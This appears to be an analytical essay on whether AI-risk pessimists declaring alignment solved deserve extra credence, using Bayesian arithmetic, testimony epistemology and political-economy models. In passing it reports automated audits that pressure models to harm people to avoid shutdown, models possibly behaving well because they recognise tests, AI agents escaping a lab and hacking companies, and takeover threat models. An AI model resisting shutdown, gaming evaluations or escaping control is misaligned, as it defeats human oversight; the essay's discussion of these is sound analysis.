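# Whether longtime AI risk pessimists declaring alignment solved would carry special evidential weight

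## What a former pessimist's verdict would say and where matters stand

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models) shape a model's behavior through training rather than writing it out line by line. They train the model on a vast body of human text, reward some kinds of output over others, and then test how it behaves. A model that behaves well in tests might behave differently with more ability and less supervision.

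Some researchers have warned for years that building AI systems that surpass people will end badly, perhaps in human extinction. If one of them announced that alignment was solved, many listeners would find this more convincing than the same announcement from someone who had never worried. Whether they should depends on exactly what the announcement claims, who makes it and what that person loses by making it.

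Researchers often state their worry as p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The numbers are hard to compare. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. Hinton would tell governments that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in an April 2024 question session he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which need not mean that everyone dies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if countries coordinate and invest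 heavily in safety.

Greenblatt's condition shows why a falling p(doom) is a poor proxy for a verdict on alignment. Someone's estimate can fall because they now expect governments to halt the most dangerous projects or AI progress to stall. Neither belief implies that anyone knows how to make a very capable system safe.

### Three claims that go by the name "solved"

The most modest claim is that current models mostly behave as their makers intend. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) supports this claim with results from Anthropic's automated audits. In each audit, one AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the target to misbehave. Another model then grades the exchange. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that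 May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it again in November. Leike calls the measure "very imperfect". A model may recognize a test and behave well for that reason, though Leike's team at Anthropic estimated that this explained only a small part of the gain.

Events since then have made even the modest claim harder to state. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. One can still say that models *mostly* behave as intended, but "mostly" now has to allow for failures this serious.

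A stronger claim is that known methods will suffice if the work continues. In the 2010s many researchers thought they might have to get alignment right on the first try or face extinction. Instead, developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so researchers can make mistakes, study them and correct them. For this reason, Leike thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable". To finish solving it, he proposes building a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research, and having it work out how to align its far more capable successors. He argues that people can check such a model because alignment research is their own field.

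This claim is conditional, and people who accept some version of it differ considerably about the danger. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes growing less pessimistic over the past half-decade, but guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and doubts that the rest will be finished in time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation, since by his estimate they must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks society accepts from technologies such as nuclear reactors.

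The strongest claim, that alignment is solved, means that people can now build AI systems far more capable than themselves without serious risk that those systems act against human interests. Leike's post firmly rejects this claim, as its title suggests. Researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read what their models produce and judge its quality. If they could not follow a system's actions, they would be adjusting it to raise a score that they could neither inspect nor fully trust. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) likewise combines a favorable view of current models with serious worry about later ones.

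Only the strongest claim contradicts what the pessimists have been saying, because their thesis was always about systems that exceed human ability. A pessimist who says that today's models behave well, or that a solution exists, has retracted nothing, so the testimony lacks the sacrifice that is supposed to give it special weight.

### Who the longtime pessimists are

A longtime pessimist is a researcher who has said publicly for years that alignment is hard and failure is likely. This definition excludes some people whom the press tends to group with the pessimists. Leike has written optimistically about alignment since 2022. Amodei's 25% estimate of a bad outcome is alarming from someone who sells AI, but it still makes a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Private pessimism does not count either, because others cannot check it and nobody loses face by abandoning it.

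Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, fit the definition better than anyone. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research meant to let people build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It then turned to raising the alarm. On April 1, 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). A New York Times profile of him, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opened with his estimate of a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill the reporter.

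*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on September 16, 2025. It was an instant bestseller, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber the following January. Even opponents treat Yudkowsky as the person whose arguments they need to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject the book's case, call him the AI safety community's "central figure". The commitment to this view also involves money, though a modest amount by the industry's standards. MIRI's 2025 appeal, its first in six years, sought $6 million to spread the message that the race to superintelligence is heading for disaster.

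These two would have to take back claims in MIRI's argument, which runs in steps. MIRI argues first that nothing stops AI at the human level, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to better-than-human play in three days. It then argues that systems so capable will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones because present methods give developers too little control over which goals a model ends up with. A superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal, so MIRI concludes that people should expect to die out if researchers build one with roughly today's knowledge and techniques.

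A verdict that alignment is solved would remove the step about wrong goals but leave most of this argument intact. Yudkowsky might say that he had misjudged the problem and that ordinary methods had been adequate all along, which would retract two decades' work. Or he might say that somebody had found a new method. The old warnings about the old methods could then all remain true, and MIRI could even claim that it had been aiming at the right target in its technical program. Yudkowsky would have to concede much less in the second case, but still a lot, because he has forecast failure as well as difficulty. In an August 2026 debate with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, which gustaf (2026) transcribed in *Transcript*, he said he expected the alignment of superintelligent systems to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". A pessimist who had said only "this is hard,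 and we have not done it yet" could welcome a solution while conceding almost nothing.

### The argument in its simplest form

People who would give a former pessimist's verdict extra weight seldom spell out why. The reasoning seems to be this:

1. The speaker has said in public, for years, that alignment is unsolved and that failure is likely.
2. Announcing that it is now solved costs the speaker something, such as standing among colleagues, a readership or an income.
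3. People seldom pay such a cost to say what they do not believe.
4. Someone who has spent years finding flaws in proposed solutions is unlikely to be taken in by a bad one.
5. Therefore the speaker's verdict is better evidence that alignment is solved than an optimist's verdict would be.

The first three steps establish at most that the speaker is sincere. The fourth, which people most often leave out, has to show why that sincerity is evidence that the claim is true. The conclusion is also only that a former pessimist's announcement is stronger evidence than an optimist's. An optimist might well have announced success whether or not anyone had achieved it, so the optimist's announcement tells a listener little. Its likelihood ratio (the probability of the announcement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false) is close to one. The pessimist's announcement could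 therefore be stronger evidence than the optimist's and still be weak.

Critics can object on three grounds: employment by a developer, status incentives and belief drift. A verdict that alignment is solved would ruin the founder of MIRI, but it might suit a researcher whose salary and shares depend on a company that wants to sell more capable models, and then step 2 is false for that researcher. Status incentives also threaten step 2, because a famous convert gains a new audience, interviews and a name for open-mindedness, which may outweigh the friends lost. Belief drift, a gradual change of view caused by surroundings, role or habit rather than by evidence about the question, undermines step 4. A researcher who has drifted is sincere and would willingly accept the personal losses that follow from the verdict, so showing those losses does not rule out drift.

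A more cynical objection is that the warnings served the AI industry all along. If so, retracting them would hardly be a statement against interest, and the argument would fail at its first step. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx regards tales of AI apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the companies' products. Wennerberg does not accept the charge and thinks the researchers are sincere. The charge also fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since they want the industry's central project stopped. But a listener who shares Marx's suspicion will take a declaration that alignment is solved as more marketing, whoever makes it.

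### Where matters stand in December 2026

No prominent longtime pessimist appears to have declared alignment solved without qualification, but several researchers have become much more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The month before, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Dalrymple's figure assumes no further progress on alignment, which brings it closer than most to an unqualified verdict, but even a 5% chance of extinction is a serious risk.

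Headlines can make such shifts look larger than they are. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported in January that Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning who had prominently warned about AI risk for several years, had grown more optimistic "by a big margin" because of his own new research. He was expressing greater hope in a line of research, which amounts to a claim that the problem can be solved, though someone who read only the headline might think he had declared it solved.

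Most of these changes of mind came in the winter of 2025–26, before the summer's incidents with escaped agents. Most prominent statements this autumn have been pessimistic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Also in November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted by Wennerberg, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage within a year.

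Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened either. In their anniversary review of the book in September, they offered a thousand free copies because "we need all hands on deck". On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky had previously named as a dangerous threshold for AI. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that the proof should reassure people because superhuman research ability has arrived before AI systems can act with broad independence in the world, which Snider considers the safer order. Snider grants that the result points to very rapid progress, and asks only that readers not raise their p(doom) because of it.

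## How much one verdict should move a listener's probability

A listener can quantify the weight of a former pessimist's verdict by estimating its likelihood ratio. The denominator of that ratio matters more than anything else about the speaker. It is the speaker's false-verdict rate, the probability that they would announce a solution if there were none.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a person's word alone can justify a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), reductionists trace the reliability of testimony to other sources of knowledge, such as perception and memory, while anti-reductionists treat testimony as a source in its own right. A listener doesn't need to settle that dispute here. Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001) that a default right to believe people doesn't help when two experts contradict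 each other, since nobody can believe both. A pessimist who declares alignment solved contradicts former allies, so the listener has to weigh one speaker against the others.

### From 10% to 77%

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, has a version that needs only one multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies it to evidence in court:

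*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the listener's odds before the announcement, and the posterior odds are their odds after it.

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is solved. A longtime pessimist would have a 30% chance of announcing a solution if one existed, since a cautious person may take years to be convinced, and a 1% chance if none existed. (These numbers, and all later ones about pessimists and optimists, are illustrative and have not been measured.) The likelihood ratio is 30, so the listener's odds should move from 1:9 to 30:9, which is a probability of 77%. An optimist might have a 90% chance of announcing a solution if one existed and a 60% chance if none existed. That ratio is 1.5, so the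 listener should move only to 14%, even though the optimist is three times as likely as the pessimist to announce a real solution.

In the example, the verdict has a 23% chance of being false, even though the false-verdict rate is only 1%. Treating the two figures as the same is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The encyclopedia illustrates it with blood from a crime scene that matches the defendant and would also match 5% of unrelated people. If a juror put the chance that the defendant was the source at 1% before the test, the match should raise it to about 17%, but the juror may wrongly conclude that it is 95%.

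The starting point matters as much with alignment. After the same announcement by the same pessimist, a listener who began at 1% should end at 23%, and one who began at 50% should end at 97%. They could agree completely about the speaker and still disagree about whether to believe the verdict. To settle that, they would have to look at the state of alignment research.

### What a 10% chance of a compromised speaker does

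The pessimist in this example makes only honest mistakes. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) offers a way to include errors caused by bias, whether deliberate or not. In this model of political testimony, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert speaks at random, and a wholly biased source backs whatever suits its side, true or not. Bias can also come from slanted information or poor reasoning, so the model covers belief drift as well as the influence of salaries.

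Say there is a 10% chance that a job, a gain in status or belief drift would lead the pessimist to announce a solution whatever the truth. In the other 90% of cases the pessimist behaves as before. The probability of the announcement if alignment is solved becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 0.37. If alignment is not solved, it becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.109. The ratio drops from 30 to about 3.4, and the listener should end at 27% instead of 77%. Even much smaller chances do a lot of damage:

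| Chance of a verdict whatever the truth | Probability of verdict if solved | Probability of verdict if not solved | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.010 | 30 | 77% |
| 1% | 0.307 | 0.020 | 15 | 63% |
| 5% | 0.335 | 0.060 | 5.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.370 | 0.109 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.440 | 0.208 | 2.1 | 19% |

Possible compromise weakens the evidence almost entirely by raising the false-verdict rate. A 10% chance of compromise raises the probability of a true verdict by about a quarter, but it multiplies the probability of a false one by eleven. Honest error accounts for only 0.009 of the resulting 0.109.

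Greater expertise cannot make up for the risk that a pessimist's judgment is compromised. If a pessimist would always announce a real solution and never a false one unless compromised, a 10% chance of compromise still limits the verdict's likelihood ratio to 10, which raises the listener's probability to 53%. So a listener deciding how much to trust a convert will usually learn more from the convert's employment and circumstances than from further proof of ability.

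The direction of the bias matters too. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance the pessimist is too proud or too invested ever to concede. The two probabilities fall to 0.27 and 0.009, and the ratio is still 30. Stubbornness makes an announcement rarer without making it less credible. This part of the case for giving pessimists special weight is sound, and Young and de‐Wit's model likewise predicts that a claim persuades more when it goes against the speaker's bias. Whether a given pessimist's incentives still run that way is a separate question.

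An unlikely claim should also change what the listener thinks of the person making it. Someone who says the Earth is flat, for example, loses credibility. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian models built on this idea, one by Bovens and Hartmann and the other by Olsson and Angere. In the worked example, the listener initially gave a 10% probability that the pessimist was compromised. After the announcement, that probability should rise to 74%, because compromise is a more likely explanation than a real solution or an honest mistake.

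How much the suspicion grows depends on what the listener already believed about alignment. Someone who began at 1% should now be 90% sure that the speaker is compromised, and someone who began at 50% should be 42% sure. Both are reasoning correctly, but a community that judges converts this way can easily dismiss all of them. *Knowledge through social networks* treats the plausibility of a claim as a guide to the reliability of sources a listener has never met. The listener knows more about a longtime pessimist, such as their years of published argument and their employer, and can use this to set the 10% higher or lower before the announcement.

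### One convert among fifty

So far the listener has picked one pessimist in advance and waited for that person's verdict. In practice, people hear about whichever pessimist has changed sides. If 50 pessimists form their views independently and each has a 1% false-verdict rate, the chance that at least one issues a false verdict is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

The same arithmetic applies in crime laboratories. An examiner matching a cut wire to a tool may compare many stretches of the two surfaces, and each comparison could produce a coincidental match. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* reports that, at an error rate of 0.7% per comparison, 14 comparisons bring the chance of at least one false match close to 10%.

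A listener who learns only that "a pessimist" has declared alignment solved should therefore raise their probability much less than one who hears it from a person chosen beforehand. At least one of the 50 would almost certainly say so if alignment were solved, but there is a 39% chance that at least one would say so even if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 22%.

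The listener usually also knows that the other 49 have said nothing. Each would have stayed silent with probability 0.70 if alignment were solved and 0.99 if it were not, so each silence multiplies the odds by about 0.71. Ten silences are enough to cancel one announcement. After all 49 silences, the listener's probability falls to about one in seven million.

That figure isn't believable, because it assumes that 49 silences are independent. False assumptions of independence have done harm in court. In the British case of Sally Clark, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two infants in such a family dying of sudden infant death syndrome was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, which treats the deaths as independent even though shared genes or surroundings may put both children at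 risk. The jury convicted Clark of murdering her sons, and she later won her appeal.

Pessimists' silences also have common causes. If all 49 are waiting for one respected colleague to speak first, their silences count as one, and the listener's probability falls only from 77% to 70%. In the first week after a result comes out, most pessimists would say nothing whether or not it was sound, but a year later their silence is hard to explain unless they doubt the result. Silence is also informative only if people are free to speak. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, imagines a tyrant who kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, which makes the resulting agreement worthless as evidence. A confidentiality agreement has the same effect by milder means. One pessimist's public rejection of the claimed solution after examining it is stronger evidence than the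 silence of any number of people who may not have read it.

A convert can do this reasoning before announcing anything. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value with some random error, and the most favorable estimate decides. When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that somebody does is about 50%. The paper compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. To correct for this, each agent should estimate what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. In one version of the model, this means acting only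 if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, and a full standard deviation when there are four.

A pessimist who is about to declare alignment solved should likewise ask why 49 colleagues with much the same information have not. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational agents with a common goal would make this correction anyway, because an agent who expected the others to act on their own impressions alone would do better by not doing the same. If that holds for pessimists, their false-verdict rate falls as their number grows, and the listener need not discount the convert so heavily. That is a strong assumption about someone who has just had an exciting idea, but the listener can at least check whether the convert explains what the other 49 have missed.

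### Several converts at once

Suppose a second pessimist declares alignment solved. Likelihood ratios from independent sources multiply, as *An Information Gap in DNA Evidence Interpretation* explains for forensic evidence. The verdicts of two honest and independent pessimists would have a combined ratio of 900, enough to take the listener from 10% to 99%.

The two pessimists may also share a source of error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single cause, such as a change of mood in their circle or a move to the same company, leads both to announce a solution whether or not one exists. The probability of two announcements is then about 0.18 if alignment is solved and 0.10 if it is not. The ratio is 1.8, so the listener should end at 17%, which is lower than the 27% after one announcement. Two cautious people seldom reach the same conclusion independently, even when it is true, so two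 announcements are more likely than one to result from the shared cause. If a real solution would also convince both together, because both would read the same paper, the listener ends at 29%, and the second announcement adds only about two percentage points.

Goldman proves a general result of this kind. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener has taken the guru's opinion into account, a follower's agreement adds nothing, however reliable the guru is. The same is true of a follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 80% or 40% of the time, so long as that percentage is the same for true opinions as for false ones. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second person could have relied on a separate experiment, or could have listened to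 the first person's reasons and looked for objections that the first had never considered.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey points to people who rely on a source only after checking that it is reliable, an argument that Zach Barnett sets out and answers in *Belief Dependence*. These people's agreement is evidence about the source's reliability, which is worth something to a listener who was unsure of it.

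Barnett replies with a case in which Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements and millions of other people tell it from the strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. If Dawn says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. Everyone is reasonable and nobody is copying, but the millions count as one opinion because anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest. Barnett proposes predictability as the general test. This test can also accommodate Lackey's careful follower, since an observer could not have been sure beforehand that such a person would agree.

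Twenty pessimists who all changed their minds because of the same safety test would provide little more evidence than one. Three at rival organizations who changed their minds for different reasons would provide much stronger evidence.

### A speaker who was wrong before

Someone who predicted failure for twenty years and now announces success has apparently been wrong at least once, which may be a reason to doubt the new opinion. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* considers this kind of track record, arguing that very high confidence in a sudden leap in AI ability was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments for it had significant gaps.

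A pessimist who declares alignment solved was not necessarily wrong before, since the old warnings may have been true until somebody found a new method. The more confident the old forecast of failure was, the worse it would look. If someone solved the problem, a researcher who had put the chance of failure at 60% would have little to explain, but one who had put it at 99.5%, the figure Yudkowsky gave the Times, would have been badly wrong.

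Pessimists with a bad forecasting record can still have a low false-verdict rate. Those who were wrong in the past erred by demanding too much of proposed solutions, and people with that fault seldom accept a bad one. The objection is much stronger if the reversal reveals poor judgment in general. Suppose there is an even chance that the speaker is a bad judge who would announce a solution with probability 0.10 whether or not one existed. The likelihood ratio then falls from 30 to 3.6 and the listener ends at 29%, so poor judgment can weaken the verdict about as much as a compromising job can. But if the original 0.30 and 0.01 already describe a person with this record, lowering the ratio again for past mistakes counts them twice.

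### Once the reasons are public

A pessimist who announced a solution would presumably say what it was. Others could then examine it, and it is not obvious why they should still care who proposed it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, makes the case for ignoring the speaker. He compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent. If each merely asserts something surprising about rocks, the listener should believe the geologist. If each gives an equally good technical case, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

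A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favor, and these arguments convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a listener who has the arguments no longer needs the sign. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery for 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, so statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

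Kelly makes a similar point with an insurance analogy. A company charges teenagers more because it cannot observe how recklessly each one drives. If it could charge for recklessness directly, it should not also charge for age. A listener who has weighed all of a researcher's reasons and then counts the researcher's belief as another reason seems to make the same mistake. The researcher would not count that belief as a reason either. Kelly does not find this argument decisive, though, because people can misjudge what their evidence supports, and a reasonable person's conclusion is some evidence of what it does support.

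*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) argues against the converse principle, that a rational person's judgment screens off the evidence behind it, although Weatherson thinks many popular theories in epistemology depend on this principle. If it were true, a listener who knew the judgment could ignore the reasons for it.

Arguments fully screen off authority only if the listener has all the reasons and can judge them. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and that judging a step may take intuitions built up over thirty years. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter added that a single flaw can ruin an argument and a partial check may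 miss it.

These limits apply fairly strongly to alignment. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a claim about AI systems more capable than people also depends on whether the proof's assumptions describe those systems, or on whether results from weaker models will carry over. Few listeners could judge that themselves. Suppose a listener has studied the published case, found nothing wrong with it, and put the probability that it is sound at 80%. A pessimist who has searched it for hidden flaws might endorse it with probability 0.60 if it is sound and 0.30 if it is not. That endorsement would raise the listener's probability to 89%. An endorsement from an optimist, with corresponding probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, would raise it only to 82%.

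## Why a statement that costs the speaker is believed

A pessimist's verdict is strong evidence only if the pessimist would very rarely declare alignment solved when it wasn't. People usually expect this restraint because reversing position would hurt the pessimist. Economists and political scientists have worked out conditions under which this reasoning holds, and American courts have long applied a version of it to witnesses.

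### Advice that goes against an adviser's leaning

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a decision maker can sometimes do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. In his model, advisers reduce complicated information to a simple recommendation, and each has a known leaning, which the model takes as given. Under some reasonable conditions, a decision maker who wants the best expected result should consult an adviser who shares their own leaning. This follows from wanting the best result rather than from wishful thinking, and it holds even if biased advice is no easier or more pleasant to get than neutral advice.

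Suppose an official has to decide whether to lift restrictions on very capable AI systems. The official thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is solved and would lift the restrictions only if that chance were at least 70%. A neutral adviser is right 80% of the time, whether or not alignment is solved. If the adviser says that alignment is solved, the official's probability rises to 31%. If the adviser says that it is unsolved, the probability falls. The restrictions stay in either case, so the advice is of no use to the official even though the adviser is usually right.

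Now suppose the official consults the pessimist from the earlier odds calculation, who announces 30% of real solutions. If the pessimist says that alignment is solved, the official's estimate that it is solved would rise from 10% to 77%, and the official would lift the restrictions. There is only a 4% chance of that verdict. Otherwise, the pessimist will say that alignment is unsolved, which lowers the estimate to 7% and leaves the restrictions in place. The pessimist is still the better adviser for this official, because only the pessimist could say something that would change the decision.

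The pessimist's advantage depends on what is at stake. An official who would lift the restrictions at 15% should prefer the neutral adviser, because the pessimist would fail to report 70% of real solutions. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and argued that unexpected advice from a biased source is especially useful to leaders who have to answer for their mistakes. A government deciding whether to trust AI systems more capable than people would be in that position.

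The advisers in Calvert's model never give surprising advice just to gain influence. A real adviser might do so after noticing that officials listened only to unexpected advice. Judging whether a reversal would still be credible therefore requires modeling the speaker's choices as well as the listener's.

### When a reversal is credible

Richard Nixon had a long anticommunist record when, as president, he opened relations with China. The phrase "only Nixon could go to China" now describes any policy that only its natural opponent can carry out. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) explain such episodes by what voters learn from a proposal. They conclude that a policy's credibility depends on the combination of the policy and the person proposing it.

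An earlier version, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), contains a simple model of a referendum. With numbers that satisfy its conditions, it works like this:

1. Policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0, a left-wing policy at −1 and a right-wing policy at 1. In ordinary circumstances the typical voter would ideally like 0, and the left-wing leader would like −0.6.
2. Unusual circumstances can shift everyone's ideal by 1.2. There is a 20% chance of a shift to the left, a 20% chance of a shift to the right and a 60% chance of no shift. The leader learns which has happened and the voter does not.
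3. The leader proposes one of the two policies or leaves things alone.
4. The voter accepts or rejects the proposal. Each of them wants the final policy to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

The leader proposes the left-wing policy in ordinary circumstances, because −0.6 is closer to −1 than to 0, and also after a shift to the left. A voter who sees this proposal should therefore put the chance that circumstances call for it at 20/80, or 25%, and reject it. After a shift to the right, however, the leader's ideal is 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0. Only then does the leader propose the right-wing policy, so the voter can be certain that circumstances call for it and accepts. If a right-wing leader made the same proposal, the voter would put the chance that circumstances call for it at only 25% and reject it.

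The general version requires the leader's leaning to be strong enough to decide the matter in ordinary circumstances, but weak enough for unusual circumstances to overcome it. It also requires each unusual shift to have a probability below one third, because otherwise the voter would accept the left-wing policy too.

A longtime pessimist's warnings are like the left-wing leader's usual proposals, and declaring alignment solved is like the leader's reversal. The first condition requires that the pessimist would keep warning if the evidence were mixed. A pessimist who would switch sides on mixed evidence gives the listener much less information by switching. If the second condition fails, the pessimist would never declare alignment solved, however strong the evidence.

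The same reasoning makes a speaker's usual statements less credible. The voter rejects the left-wing leader's usual proposal even when it would benefit everyone, which Cukierman and Tommasi compare to crying wolf. Listeners who would believe a pessimist's reversal because it was out of character also have reason to discount the pessimist's warnings, including the correct ones.

The voter's certainty also rests on the strong assumptions that the leader knows the circumstances perfectly and that the voter knows exactly where the leader stands. A pessimist judging a new alignment method may be mistaken, and their published record shows only where they stood when they wrote it.

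Cukierman and Tommasi relax the second assumption in a model of an election. A party's preferred policy depends partly on circumstances and partly on internal politics that voters cannot see. When the party makes an unexpected move, voters have to guess how much of it each cause explains. The share they attribute to circumstances equals the variance of circumstances divided by the combined variance of both causes. If internal politics has three times the variance of circumstances, that share is a quarter.

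A pessimist's reversal might be partly due to things the listener can't see, such as a new circle of friends, a pending job offer or weariness with predicting disaster. The more these could have changed since the pessimist's last clear statement, the less of the reversal the listener should attribute to evidence about alignment.

In the election model, a left-wing government that moves to the right gains votes by coming closer to the typical voter. But the move also suggests that circumstances favor right-wing policies, which helps the right-wing challenger. The first effect is larger only if internal politics varies more than circumstances do, in which case voters attribute less than half of the surprise to circumstances. A reversal therefore wins votes overall only when it is a fairly weak signal. A former pessimist might likewise become popular by moving toward what most people already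 think, so the popularity of a reversal is poor evidence that it was well founded.

The historical cases fit the theory but do not prove it. For ten years Menachem Begin opposed trading land for peace, but as Israel's prime minister he returned the Sinai to Egypt. Carlos Menem, the Argentine president whose Peronist party had stood for protectionism, opened the economy and privatized state companies. Cukierman and Tommasi also cite a comparison of 13 market reforms, of which right-wing governments carried out only three.

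Another possible reason for Menem's success is that the people best able to stop him were his own supporters. When his centrist predecessor, Raúl Alfonsín, tried to privatize, unions linked to the Peronists were among his fiercest opponents. Similarly, if Yudkowsky declared alignment solved, many people who would normally attack such a claim might hold back out of loyalty, so the claim would meet less resistance without being any more likely to be true.

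The politicians in Cukierman and Tommasi's model also commit to the policies they propose. A pessimist who publishes an essay commits to very little and can take it back a month later. Closing a campaigning organization or returning its donations would be harder to undo, and would be better evidence of conviction.

### Changing one's mind early and late in a career

Speakers may also care about looking competent, which can distort what they say about their own changes of mind. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over several periods. In each period the manager privately learns something about the project's value and adjusts the investment. Able managers receive more precise information. Observers judge the manager's ability from the investments alone, and the manager cares about both this judgment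 and profits.

Suppose everyone starts with the same rough estimate of the project's value, with a standard deviation of 1. Each new piece of information is four times as precise as this estimate for an able manager, and only equally precise for a weak one. If both revise their estimates honestly by Bayes' theorem, their typical revisions (measured by standard deviation) are:

| | First revision | Second revision |
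|---|---|---|
| Able manager | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Weak manager | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Able managers make larger revisions at first because their new information is more reliable, so managers who want to look able exaggerate what they have just learned. By the second revision, an able manager already knows most of what there is to know. A big change then suggests that the earlier information was poor, so managers who want to look able change too little.

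A junior researcher who announces a dramatic change of mind about alignment may be exaggerating it. A researcher who has warned about AI risk for twenty years has an incentive to understate any change, since a large revision would make those years look badly spent. If such a person does reverse their position, the evidence that moved them was probably strong enough to overcome this reluctance. The same reluctance means that a small public softening by a veteran may conceal a larger private one.

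This protection is weaker if the facts have changed. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the project has a fixed value that the manager gradually discovers. A pessimist who credits a newly invented method does not have to disown the old warnings, so a big revision would be less embarrassing.

If a researcher's audience admires people who change their minds, a dramatic late reversal may improve the researcher's reputation for competence, and the incentive to revise one's views too little may disappear.

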